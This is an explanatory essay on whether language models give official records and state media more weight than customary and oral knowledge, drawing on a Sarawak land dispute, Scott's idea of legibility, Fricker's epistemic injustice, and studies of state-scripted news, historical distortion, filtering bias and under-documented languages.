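# Do language models favour official records over customary and oral knowledge?

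## What makes knowledge legible to a state, and how that could matter for a language model

States keep written records of land, people and events. Many communities preserve the same kinds of facts through custom, speech and memory, which do not always agree with the official records. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, and people ask them about history, law and land, where the two kinds of source may conflict. If the models give official records too much weight, they could repeat old administrative errors in many answers.

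A dispute in Sarawak, a Malaysian state on Borneo, illustrates such a conflict. In October 2022 the state's Forest Department gave the people of Rumah Jeffery, a village of about 60 Indigenous Iban, thirty days to pull down their longhouse and leave. The department accused them of trespassing by building and farming in a protected forest; the villagers hold that the land is theirs by Iban custom. Human Rights Watch, in *Facing the Bulldozers* (2025), found that the state had also leased the land to a timber company, Zedtee, part of it for selective logging and part for clearing and replanting. Human Rights Watch wrote in *Sarawak* (2026) that "a forest can look empty on a concession map," and the official papers here put the land in three contradictory classes, none of which provides for a village.

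Sarawak's Land Code recognises native customary land, in principle, only where the rights existed before 1 January 1958. Residents told Harada, in *Ongoing Threat of Forced Eviction*, that their people had lived in the area since about the 1930s. Zedtee says no Iban community settled in its plantation area before 1964. An old official record helps the villagers. Human Rights Watch obtained a map that British colonial surveyors published in 1958 from air force photographs taken in 1951, and it shows huts and patches of shifting cultivation inside the boundary that the village claims. Somebody was therefore farming there in 1951, but nobody can tell from the air whose huts they were. The cultivated patches cover 34 of the 521 hectares claimed, and the present longhouse dates only from 2017, when its families split from a village across the river. By July 2026 officials had said that they would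 not evict the village by force, but they had not publicly withdrawn the order.

### The map made for outsiders

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to mean the standard, written form that lets a state read and administer people and land. The Sarawak papers provide that form, unlike the villagers' memories. Early modern governments knew very little about their subjects' holdings, harvests or even names, and they needed to know more to tax and conscript them. One of their tools was the cadastral map, which plots each parcel of land so that officials can link it to a taxpayer.

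Villagers did not need such a map because they all knew who held the meadow by the river, what its fodder was worth and what dues it carried. Distant officials knew none of this, so surveyors drew the borders between parcels to a uniform scale and left the insides blank. Assessors then added a few facts relevant to tax, such as soil class and average yield. A field recorded as wheat might also supply bedding straw, rabbits and mushrooms. In Scott's account, officials often knew of these uses but left them out because they would have complicated a simple formula.

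An incomplete map does little harm as long as everyone treats it as incomplete. Scott's stronger claim is that a state can change reality to match its map. Under the Permanent Settlement in British India, the people who paid the land tax became full owners, with rights of sale and inheritance that had not existed before, and millions of cultivators and labourers lost their customary access to the land. From then on, the register was a good guide to who legally owned the land but a poor guide to who had used it earlier. In Russia, by contrast, some peasants registered the consolidated farms that reformers wanted but kept working their scattered strips, so the records did not match how the land was used.

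Scott does not conclude that villagers are always right. The same simplifications make public health measures and poor relief possible, and an overview of a whole country can reveal things that no single farmer could see. Scott also grants that local practical knowledge is often tied to domination and exclusion. A custom may accurately reflect who controls a forest and still be unjust to the people it shuts out.

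### Written custom and spoken records

The materials in the Rumah Jeffery case do not divide into accurate written records from the state and mistaken oral accounts from the community. Four terms help to distinguish these materials.

An official record is a document that a state body makes or certifies, such as the eviction notice or the map of 1958. Customary knowledge consists of the rules, rights and facts that a community holds and applies through its own practice, whether or not a state has written them down. One example is the Iban rule by which the departing families kept their share of forest and fields. Oral tradition is an account passed by word of mouth across generations, beyond the lifetime of any witness. The villagers' story that their ancestors came from Entabai, by boat to Kapit and then on foot, is one or is becoming one. Oral testimony is a living person's spoken account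 of what that person saw, did or was told. The village chief, Jeffery Nang, testifies that in May 2022 Zedtee's forest manager promised a paved road and water pipes in return for logging. The company denies making any such offer.

Custom can be written down. The villagers keep a visitors' logbook, which a Forest Department official and a police sergeant signed when they came in April 2023 to demand that the village leave. An Iban association has recorded the coordinates of the village's boundary, with its graveyards and orchards. Courts can also recognise custom in law. Indonesia's Constitutional Court has ruled that customary forests lie outside the state forest, according to UN-REDD, the United Nations programme on forests and climate.

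Official records can themselves rest on speech. When Florence attempted a census of its territory in 1427, a typical Tuscan householder had no surname and identified himself to the officials by declaring a chain of names, such as Luigi, son of Giovanni, son of Paolo. Scott writes that in medieval England, a clerk who needed a second name for the tax roll and got none from the taxpayer would invent one, and many people probably never learned what the clerk had written. The official in charge of enforcing the Sarawak eviction notice told Human Rights Watch that its content was identical to that of Zedtee's complaint, so the official record repeated a private party's allegation.

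### Where a model could favour the record

A language model is essentially a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its developers adjust its internal numbers over a vast body of writing, the training data, until the predictions improve, and then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The model learns associations rather than a record of who first observed each fact, and associations that occur often and in many contexts tend to be stronger.

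*Holes in the web*, an October 2025 Aeon essay by a Cornell University researcher, uses food to illustrate how a language model can exaggerate what is common in its training data. Suppose that 60 per cent of the training text on favourite foods mentions pizza, 30 per cent pasta and 10 per cent biriyani. Asked about favourite foods a hundred times, the model may well answer "pizza" more than sixty times and may never answer "biriyani". The essay attributes this to the aim of predicting the likeliest next word, but a model that drew its words strictly in proportion to the probabilities it had learned would answer "pizza" about sixty times. The excess comes largely from settings that favour likely words and from later training on ratings. Even without that excess, the selection of training data is one place where official sources could gain an advantage, before anybody has asked a question.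 If fifty newspapers copy a ministry's statement about a forest, the training data contains fifty instances of one observation, but nothing from an elder who has only ever spoken about the same forest.

Retrieval may also favour official sources. Many systems fetch documents when a user asks a question and answer from them, so somebody has to decide which documents the system may fetch and how to rank them. The Aeon essay describes a chatbot that advises more than 8 million farmers in four countries of Asia and Africa, mostly from the databases of government advisories and international development organisations. A senior leader on the project acknowledged that it leaves out local practices that might work, because the research literature does not document them. The essay attributes this choice to liability rather than to what is most useful or true, because an organisation can defend having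 relied on a recognised source if the advice goes wrong.

Suppose a user pastes in both the register entry and the villagers' conflicting statement. If the model favours the register, missing text cannot be the whole explanation. The model may have a source preference, meaning that it accepts the same claim more readily from one named source than from another. Experiments have found such a preference for government sources. Adding more oral history to the training data might not change this preference, and weighing sources evenly would not help an account that never reaches the model.

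### The public charge, and Fricker's two injustices

Critics of AI have mostly complained that models leave knowledge out. The Aeon essay argues that the most popular models privilege ways of knowing that are "typically Western and institutional" and marginalise those that live in oral traditions, bodily practice and languages with little digital text. As people come to rely on these models, and as the models' output fills the web that later models are trained on, the neglected knowledge becomes even harder to find. The researcher does not blame AI for starting this neglect. For example, an Indian non-profit that has documented more than 8,600 local farming practices cannot get funding without scientific validation, and cannot afford the validation without funding.

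Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*, from June 2026, reports harsher criticism. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation and a fellow at Queen's University in Canada, told Axios that language models' answers increasingly shape how people understand "what's true and legitimate". He added that communities keep some knowledge private on purpose. Nick Couldry, co-author of a book on data and colonialism, called the taking of data itself "deeply colonial". These complaints are in tension, because collecting more data is not a remedy for a model's lack of a community's knowledge if the community withheld it.

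Critics also sometimes overstate what gaps in the training data show. Knowledge can be missing from the data and still be unreliable, as the Aeon essayist acknowledges. The essayist's father took a herbal preparation instead of having surgery and the tumour disappeared, but the essayist still doubts that the herbs did it. We also can't infer from these gaps how a model will treat an unwritten claim once it is given that claim.

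Philosophers have terms for the moral side of the complaint. Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes hearers who, out of prejudice, give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Fricker's example comes from *The Talented Mr Ripley*, where Herbert Greenleaf dismisses Marge Sherwood's correct suspicion of murder with the words "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". Fricker's other kind, hermeneutical injustice, arises earlier, when a society lacks the concepts that people need to make sense of their own experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of women with post-partum depression before doctors recognised the condition. A land register with no category for shared forest seems only distantly related, since the Iban understand their own tenure perfectly well and the land office lacks the concept.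 On Fricker's account, misjudging a speaker's credibility without prejudice is a mistake and not an injustice, so showing that a model underrates villagers' testimony would not settle whether it had wronged them.

### When a preference becomes a bias

Legibility bias here means giving an official or written source more weight than its accuracy on the question warrants. There is a respectable case that the accuracy of records often justifies preferring them. A record is fixed and dated, and other people can check it. The 1958 map is persuasive because the airmen who took the photographs in 1951 had no stake in a quarrel with Zedtee, whereas the villagers and the company both now have much to gain from their version of events. A model cannot walk the boundary or question the chief, so leaning towards the document may be sensible.

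The rival hypothesis is that a model that favours official records repeats the state's omissions. Officials record what they need, and later readers mistake gaps in the records for empty land. In 2025 an Indonesian task force reclaimed 2 million hectares that the government classes as forest. In Mongabay's *As Indonesia reclaims forests from palm oil, smallholders bear brunt of enforcement* (2025), Difa Shafira of the Indonesian Center for Environmental Law says the rules let the task force seize land "without checking whether communities live or farm there". If nobody checked, a valley's classification as state forest is little evidence that nobody farmed there.

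The likelihood ratio makes this precise. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and to update on the evidence one multiplies the odds of the claim by it:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a careless office enters "forest" for 95 of every 100 valleys that nobody farmed and for 90 of every 100 that somebody did. The entry is only about 1.06 times as likely if nobody farmed the valley, so it is very weak evidence. Villagers claim long use in 90 of 100 cases where it is true and in 30 of 100 where it is false, a ratio of 3 in their favour. Starting from even odds, and assuming that the two sources err independently, the chance that the families did farm the valley is about 74 per cent. A more careful office, whose surveyors visited every valley, also enters "forest" for 95 of every 100 unfarmed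 valleys, but for only 5 of every 100 farmed ones. Its entry is 19 times as likely if nobody farmed the valley, and the same testimony then leaves the villagers with a chance of about 14 per cent. A model that answered "14 per cent" in both cases would be right about the careful register but badly biased in favour of the careless one, although the two entries might be identical word for word.

A test for legibility bias therefore needs to measure both how far the model leans towards the record and how often records and unwritten accounts turn out to be right on that kind of question. An experimenter can measure the first by changing only the name of the source. The second requires independent evidence of what happened, which can be hard to get. Sarawak's courts, for example, use colonial air photographs to judge whether a community occupied its land before 1958, but the authorities classify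 the photographs under the Official Secrets Act and do not release them to the communities. Human Rights Watch found its copy of the 1958 map in the National Library of Australia.

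## State-written news in training data

The example of a ministry statement copied by fifty newspapers was invented, but Chinese newspapers do print articles that the government has scripted. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced such articles into the training data of language models and looked for their effect on the models' answers. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), combines six studies. It deals with news, not land records, so it bears only indirectly on a dispute like the one at Rumah Jeffery.

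### Finding scripted text on the open web

The authors began with text that the Chinese state had visibly shaped. Some of them had earlier searched about 10 million newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 and identified 530,694 that newspapers had probably printed from a script on the orders of the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries approved news. They call the combined collection "state-coordinated media".

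Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the authors searched a public training set, CulturaX. It derives from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages on which many developers draw, and its Chinese portion holds about 189 million documents. To detect copying, the authors broke every document into overlapping runs of five words and measured how far the runs of two documents coincide. The measure, cosine similarity, is 0 for documents with no run in common and 1 for identical ones. If no run occurs twice within a document, it comes to this:

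similarity = shared runs ÷ √(runs in one document × runs in the other)

Two articles of 100 runs each reach the authors' threshold of 0.2 if they share 20 runs, as do an article of 100 runs and a web page of 400 that share 40. This much overlap is well short of a reprint, so two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Among pairs just above the threshold, one assistant saw signs that one text was copied from the other, or both from a common source, in 85.6 per cent, and the other assistant did in 94.8 per cent.

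About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese portion. The share was higher among documents that name political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

The paper also reports that the matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This overstates the contrast, because it counts official wording found on any site but only those Wikipedia pages hosted by Wikipedia itself. The makers of CulturaX removed duplicates, so a Wikipedia article may survive only as a copy on another site. When Wikipedia's text is matched in the same way as the state's, the ratio falls to about 12 to 1.

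### Official wording without an official address

Only 12.2 per cent of the matched documents came from a web address identifiable as a Chinese government site or news outlet. The figure for all Chinese documents in CulturaX was 7.64 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, since no list of such addresses is complete. Party and state outlets are prominent among the sites with the most matches, but the top ten also include a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

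Most of these pages share passages with a scripted article but are otherwise about something else, or about several things. Waight and colleagues think that the crawl collects some of this text directly from outlets that must carry government scripts. They think it more often picks up standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet, often without anyone ordering it.

A model that learns from such a page gets the official wording but not the official label. A developer who threw out every known government and news site would leave most of the matched text in place. Nor is this source preference, because the ministry's name has dropped off and the wording gains its weight from turning up so often in training. (Repetition inside a single prompt is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

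State media's articles are also easier for AI companies to collect, because state outlets do not depend on subscriptions and tend to publish free of charge, while private publishers increasingly charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers. The think tank FDD (2026) describes the same imbalance in the web searches that chatbots run. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured it in training data. From FineWeb, another public collection of web text, they extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, counting both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the English articles, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The steepest rise came after late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and pages from controlled ones changed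 far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, so the rise reflects changes in the number of pages, not outlets changing category. With the 2022 labels the rise is similar, from 33 to 82 per cent.

State media of both kinds nevertheless made up no more than about 0.6 per cent of English pages and 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages in any crawl. The Chinese figure is about an eighth of what Waight and colleagues found, but the two studies used different collections and methods. Li and colleagues counted pages by the outlet's web address, which misses official phrases that appear on other sites, such as a machine manufacturer's.

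Smaller languages depend more on state outlets, which supply 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in the collection and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. These state-media pages come mostly from controlled outlets. In Māori the share is 6.8 per cent, all of it from independent public broadcasters, so a high share of state media need not mean propaganda. The figures cover only text published online and exclude accounts that exist only in speech.

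### What commercial models can recite

CulturaX contains text that developers could have used, but it does not show what OpenAI or Anthropic used, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models could reproduce state text from memory. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 that best distinguish the rest from those articles. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase to continue, with the model's randomness set to zero. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one took edits amounting to less than 40 per cent of the longer ending's length.

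Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general web phrases. One model completed, character for character, a stock phrase about enhancing the "Four Consciousnesses" under the guidance of Xi Jinping's thought. Several of the general phrases that the models had memorised are disclaimers in which a website says it does not endorse an article it has republished.

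These rates do not measure the state's share of the training data, because the study deliberately used common phrases, which models memorise most easily. A model could also have picked up a slogan from anywhere. For that reason, the study also tested three-sentence passages drawn at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models reproduced some of them. Whole articles were therefore probably in the training data. But a model could recite a slogan and call it propaganda in its next answer, so these results do not show that it treats the articles' claims as true.

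### Training a model on more of it

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the authors further trained copies of Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify. They chose a fairly small version that had been trained on very little Chinese. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched for topic and date, and another on ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then went through the same English-language question-answering training. The authors used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers with those of a Llama 2 given only the question-answering training, on 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

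After the model was retrained on 6,400 scripted articles, the judge rated its Chinese answer as more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. If the articles had no effect, the figure would be about 50 per cent. It measures how often the answer was more favourable, not by how much, but the examples suggest that the change could be large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied it and called China "a democratic country". After retraining on the same number of ordinary web pages, it still called China an autocratic state.

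All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so some of the shift comes from learning more Chinese. But scripted news articles shifted the answers further than unscripted ones, although both came from state-controlled papers and covered similar events.

It is harder to say how far this applies to commercial models. Text that a model sees late in training tends to influence it more, and Llama 2 saw the Chinese articles late. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that companies train on vast mixtures of text, in which propaganda appears alongside neutral and even hostile material, whereas this experiment trained a small model on almost uniform text. The researchers replied that the state's share of the mixture is not small on sensitive political topics, and that the model's training in answering questions came after the propaganda. They conceded the main point, that nobody outside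 the companies can run a realistic version of the experiment, but they fully replicated the result on the newer Llama 3.1.

### The same question in two languages

The retrained Llama 2's answers shifted most in Chinese. The effect was weaker in Japanese and weaker again in Korean, which share progressively less of their writing with simplified Chinese. This pattern suggested a way to test commercial models from outside. If state media in the training data affects the answers, a model should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

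Researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, translated the answers to hide the original language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable answer in each pair. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent, close to chance, for 191 questions unrelated to China. A larger test covered four models and used language models as judges. For questions about China, the judges chose the answer to the Chinese question in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent for GPT-4o. Answers to questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites showed the same pattern.

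China might be a special case, so the study repeated the comparison for 37 countries where at least 70 per cent of the national language's speakers live. It then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more often the answer in the national language was the more flattering one. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the national-language answer was harsher.

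The models tested in the paper had been superseded by the time it came out. The team reran the main tests on models available in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how pro-government the models' tone is in its national language relative to English. A correlation of −1 would put every country exactly on a downward-sloping line, so the pattern is very regular, but the correlation does not measure how strong the tilt is in any one country. Messing counts 38 countries because the chart on the team's web page, *Cross-National Audit*, adds China to the 37 as a reference point.

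All nine newer models in the team's *Model Audit* were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was smallest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable one in only about 59 per cent of comparisons. This was because its English answers were already strongly favourable, so a small gap between languages does not prove that a model is balanced.

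The newer models also completed a much larger share of the state phrases than the old ones did, but some of that increase may come from the method. According to the team's notes in *Memorization Evidence*, only the new models were told to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to 256 tokens (pieces of words), while the old ones were limited to 64. The team now accepts a match anywhere in the completion, so a longer completion has more chances to match. Comparing phrases within a single model avoids this problem, and in that comparison the state phrases were still completed at least as often as phrases from general web text.

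### Rival explanations

Waight and colleagues admit that each study, taken alone, has other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without state propaganda. Censorship could produce the same tilt by deleting criticism, and a search of CulturaX cannot find the deleted text. In countries with a free press, competition for readers may reward bad news, which would make answers in those countries' languages harsher even if there were no propaganda elsewhere. Developers' later training may also work better in English than in languages such as Turkmen.

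The authors have evidence against some of the alternative explanations. National pride does not explain why scripted news shifted Llama 2's answers more than unscripted news about similar events. Languages of countries with an unfree press yielded more favourable answers about the speakers' own country, but not about the United States or China, so the pattern does not extend to politics in general. It largely held when the authors compared those languages with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. They infer that state control of the media is responsible because it explains all six results better than the alternatives do.

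The referee who disliked the Llama experiment also found the difference between languages unsurprising, since models reflect their training data. The authors replied that the difference persisted despite two things that could easily have removed it. A model uses many of the same parameters for every language, and developers later train it towards values that probably do not favour authoritarian governments.

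There is a good case that state-controlled media has some influence on commercial language models. The size of that influence is much less certain, because nobody has a commercial model trained on data from a world without state-controlled media. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but predicts that they will try.

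### Favourable tone and disputed facts

A model can describe a government favourably and still correctly report who farmed a valley. Legibility bias concerns the accuracy of such factual claims, so detecting it requires a standard of accuracy, which a judge who picks the more flattering of two answers does not provide.

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) uses HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries in 45 countries and regions. For each event, the dataset pairs the mainstream scholarly account with a distortion that a government or an ideological movement has promoted. In the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, for example, a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals, but Soviet officials said nothing or described a small industrial accident. The researchers turned each event into 11 kinds of request,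 such as a plain question, a textbook passage and a museum label, and gave the resulting 5,500 prompts to five mid-sized models. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each response was closer to the scholarly account.

Under neutral prompts, failure rates on this test ranged from 10.6 per cent for Grok-3-mini to 31.6 per cent for Mistral-7B. The models presented the distorted version as the truth in only 0.8 to 4.2 per cent of the failures. More often they softened or omitted the worst facts, or treated the two versions as equally good. Ortu and colleagues give the example of a state-engineered famine described as "agricultural difficulties". Social media posts and museum labels were among the worst formats, and fact checks and textbook passages among the best.

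Some errors do not reflect deference to a government. Asked for a museum label about the 1957 disaster, one model described a burst dam that swept away villages, which is neither what happened nor what Soviet officials claimed. When the researchers explicitly asked for the distorted version, between 80.7 and 96.9 per cent of responses were non-factual, but this is stronger evidence of obedience to the user than of trust in the state.

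The numbers are also rough. No professional historian took part, most of the sources were English-language or Western, and the judges agreed with the majority of human raters 86.2 per cent of the time in a sample of 30 responses. Ortu and colleagues leave prompts in other languages to later work, although Waight and colleagues found the tilt in responses to such prompts.

Overall, the models' answers matched scholars' accounts more than governments', which is evidence against the claim that models simply repeat what states publish. But the dataset covers only events whose official versions scholars have already challenged in print. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models may be more susceptible to distorted accounts where English-language documentation is thin. Far less has been written about a longhouse in Sarawak than about the Holocaust or Stalin's purges.

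Li and colleagues tested more factual questions, about which country a disputed territory belongs to. They put 720 questions about 251 territories to four models and let the models retrieve either Wikipedia or state media before answering. Retrieving Wikipedia brought the answers closer to Wikipedia's own in seven of eight set-ups. Retrieving state media moved them further away in eight of sixteen set-ups and closer in only two. A country's outlets pulled the answers towards that country's claims, and the strongest pull came from its English-language outlets, which write for foreigners. Pooling the media of all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but not more accurate. State-run text can therefore change a factual answer, at least when an experimenter supplies it to the model. However, the study judged accuracy against a written source, and neither side's newspapers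 could settle a dispute such as who owns Crimea.

A land register is a different kind of evidence from scripted news. Governments praise their leaders whether or not the leaders deserve it, so the praise is almost no evidence that they do. A model that wrongly absorbs slogans might still be right to trust a careful register. Registers also seem less likely to influence models in the same way. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a large amount of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and largely confined to one country. The entry for a single parcel hardly fits that description, though a forestry ministry's press releases about "state forest" might.

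Their supplement includes a small study of official information that is closer to a record than to propaganda. It covers 41 vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, and they conclude that institutions other than state media can influence models too, especially through languages that belong mainly to one country. If a model gives parents their own country's schedule because the health ministry's wording appears on so many web pages in their language, the ministry has influenced the model. The answer is still correct because the ministry decides the schedule, but a ministry's decision cannot determine whether somebody was farming a valley in 1951.

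## Oral knowledge missing from training data

An elder's spoken story is much less likely to reach a language model than a ministry's press release. The story may be missing from the training data because nobody wrote it down, because a developer's filter removed the page it was on, or because the people who hold it chose not to share it. Recording might help when nobody has written a story down, but it won't fix a crude filter, and it could do real damage to a community that wants to keep its knowledge private.

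### Speech that never became web text

Wororra is a language of the Kimberley coast in north-western Australia. Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026), in *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, write that the language has "no written form to fall back on". Vaughan is a research fellow in the region and Woolagoodja is a Traditional Owner, an Aboriginal person with customary rights and duties in the land. They explain that Wororra people kept their laws, kinship and history in songs, art, dances and ceremonies, and that this knowledge was spread across the whole population and would be lost if people stopped practising it.

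That describes how Wororra people themselves passed on knowledge, but written records also exist. Over more than 40 years the lawman Sam Woolagoodja, the co-author's grandfather, shared what he knew with anthropologists, filmmakers and linguists, including the missionary Howard Coate, who filled notebooks with it. Linguists later transcribed stories with Wororra elders, and the community has published its own history. By the start of this century no fully fluent speakers remained, so some of these papers may now contain things that nobody can recite. But Sam Woolagoodja's material is held in institutions thousands of kilometres away, and some of it is in handwriting that is hard to read. A model cannot learn from such a notebook until somebody scans and publishes it.

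Many languages have no official spelling, and some have several competing ones, as Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*. They add that developers treat written text as the normal form of a language and recordings as a special case. People also have fewer occasions to write in other languages where government, courts and schools work in a former colonial language.

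Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, tried to measure the gap for 7,613 languages. They scored each language for vitality, using its number of first-language speakers and a rating of how well it passes from one generation to the next. They also scored its digital presence, using web pages, Wikipedia articles, online datasets and models, and catalogues of language archives. The gap is the difference between the two standardised scores:

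representation = digital presence − vitality

A negative result means a language has less content online than its strength among speakers would suggest. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little online content, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal of content.

Khanna and Li class about 2,000 languages, or 27 per cent, as "Invisible Giants", with above-median vitality and below-median digital presence. They describe these languages as having millions of speakers and almost nothing online, but a median split can't support that description. Only a few hundred languages in the world have even one million speakers, so most of the 2,000 must have far fewer. The published shares also put 60 per cent of languages above the median for vitality, though at most half can be. It is still plausible that many languages in daily use barely appear on the web. The web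 data come from 2023 and leave out private messages, in which speakers may write a good deal.

The study also counts languages, which does not measure how much oral knowledge is missing. People have written Javanese for more than a thousand years, so its thin presence online has little to do with orality. Even when an elder testifies in English, the best-represented language, the testimony is missing from training data if nobody recorded it.

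### Three Indian traditions, as models retell them

Some oral traditions have been printed, and a model can at least attempt those. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet and Gemini on three Indian traditions in August 2026. The first is the epic of Pabuji, a hero who protects cattle, which performer-priests in Rajasthan sing beside a painted scroll. The second is Bengali folk tales, taken from a collection that Lal Behari Day published in English in 1883. The third is the Tamil Sangam poems, a weaker example of oral tradition because they are a classical literary corpus about two thousand years old.

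For each tradition, Rathore wrote one prompt that only named it, one that added cultural detail, and one in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. Each model answered each prompt three times, which gave 54 short texts. Rathore compared them with 42 passages from English translations of the traditions, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Rathore again used cosine similarity, but here it measures similarity of content rather than shared runs of words.

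For all three traditions, both models wrote texts that were closest to passages from the right tradition. Their similarity scores averaged between 0.55 and 0.66 against those passages and between 0.41 and 0.56 against passages from the other two. But the models' texts for different traditions also resembled one another, with scores from 0.52 to 0.66. Rathore concludes that the models add some real knowledge of each tradition to a shared pattern of storytelling.

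The evidence for the shared pattern is weaker. Rathore gives no comparable similarity score for the genuine texts, so it's hard to know whether 0.66 is unusually high. The comparison also averages all of a model's texts for a tradition, which smooths out what is peculiar to each text and raises the similarity. Fifty-four texts is a small sample, and Rathore ran no significance tests.

Prompts in the regional language produced texts much further from the originals. For the Bengali tales, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.39. Rathore warns that the reference passages were in English and that the scoring program was trained mostly on English and other well-documented languages, so the measurement may account for some of this fall.

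A larger study by Bhagat and colleagues, which Rathore cites, suggests that missing text is only part of the problem. Its 108 annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88 per cent of model-written stories about Indian cultures. Yet models answered direct questions about the same material correctly about 77 per cent of the time in English. A model may therefore have learned a fact about a tradition and still fail to use it in a story.

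### What filters throw away

Before training a model, developers usually filter the crawled web pages to delete those with slurs, pornography or other unwanted content. These filters can also delete a community's own words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four such filters and tested three guardrails, which are separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content.

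The team started from about 103,000 English documents in Common Crawl and picked out sentences that mention a gender identity, a nationality or a named person whose gender and birthplace they could look up. They then recorded how often each system flagged sentences about each group. The differences were largest for Central America.

| System | What it is | Central American mentions flagged (%) | Western European mentions flagged (%) |
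|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | list of slurs | 0.2 | 15.1 |
| Shutterstock | list of sexual words | 99.3 | 46.4 |
| Dolma | toxicity classifier | 8.1 | 29.0 |
| HateBERT | abusive-language classifier | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-Guard | guardrail | 95.9 | 6.5 |
| MD-Judge | guardrail | 65.9 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | guardrail | 98.7 | 37.9 |

The paper concludes that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often, but only one of the four filters fits that conclusion for Central America. Two of the others flagged Western European mentions far more often than Central American ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

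Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates, including the 99.3 per cent, only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The figure means that the list of sexual words flagged almost all of the sentences in this set that mention Central America, not that it deletes nearly all web text about the region. Adult advertising that names women's nationalities could produce such a pattern, though the rates alone can't show whether it did.

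Two linguistics undergraduates then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. The team chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed about them, so the percentages could be quite different for flagged text in general. With only two readers, the result is also weak evidence of how people from the groups in question would decide.

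The audit tests mentions of groups in English web text, not oral knowledge. A tourist or a census office can mention Guatemalans, and a Guatemalan elder can describe a boundary without naming any nationality. The mechanism still applies to oral knowledge, since a word list deletes text whether or not it is true or useful. The readers wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information and 16 as first-person testimony, both of which are common in oral knowledge.

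Routine cleaning filters may matter more for transcripts of speech. Before the audit, Stranisci and colleagues dropped every document that was not in English or that had very few or very short sentences. These filters could remove an interview with an elder who answers in short phrases, even if it contains no offensive words, but the team did not measure how often that happens.

### Knowledge that its holders keep back

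Wororra custom restricts some knowledge by gender, age or ceremonial authority. Vaughan and Woolagoodja write that general-purpose AI has no concept of such restrictions. If somebody posted a restricted story online and a model learned it, the model could repeat it to anyone who asked.

A model can easily mistake this kind of gap for evidence that something does not exist. In an invented example, a model has seen no text about a burial ground on a disputed hill. If the community keeps its burial grounds secret, the web might contain no mention of one in 98 of every 100 cases where it exists, and in all 100 where it does not. The lack of text is then only 1.02 times as likely if the hill has no burial ground, so it is almost no evidence either way. People photograph parish churches and list them in guidebooks, so the web might contain no mention of a church in only 5 of 100 cases where one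 exists. The lack of text would then be 20 times as likely if there were no church. A model that drew the same conclusion in both cases would wrongly count the community's secrecy as strong evidence that the burial ground does not exist.

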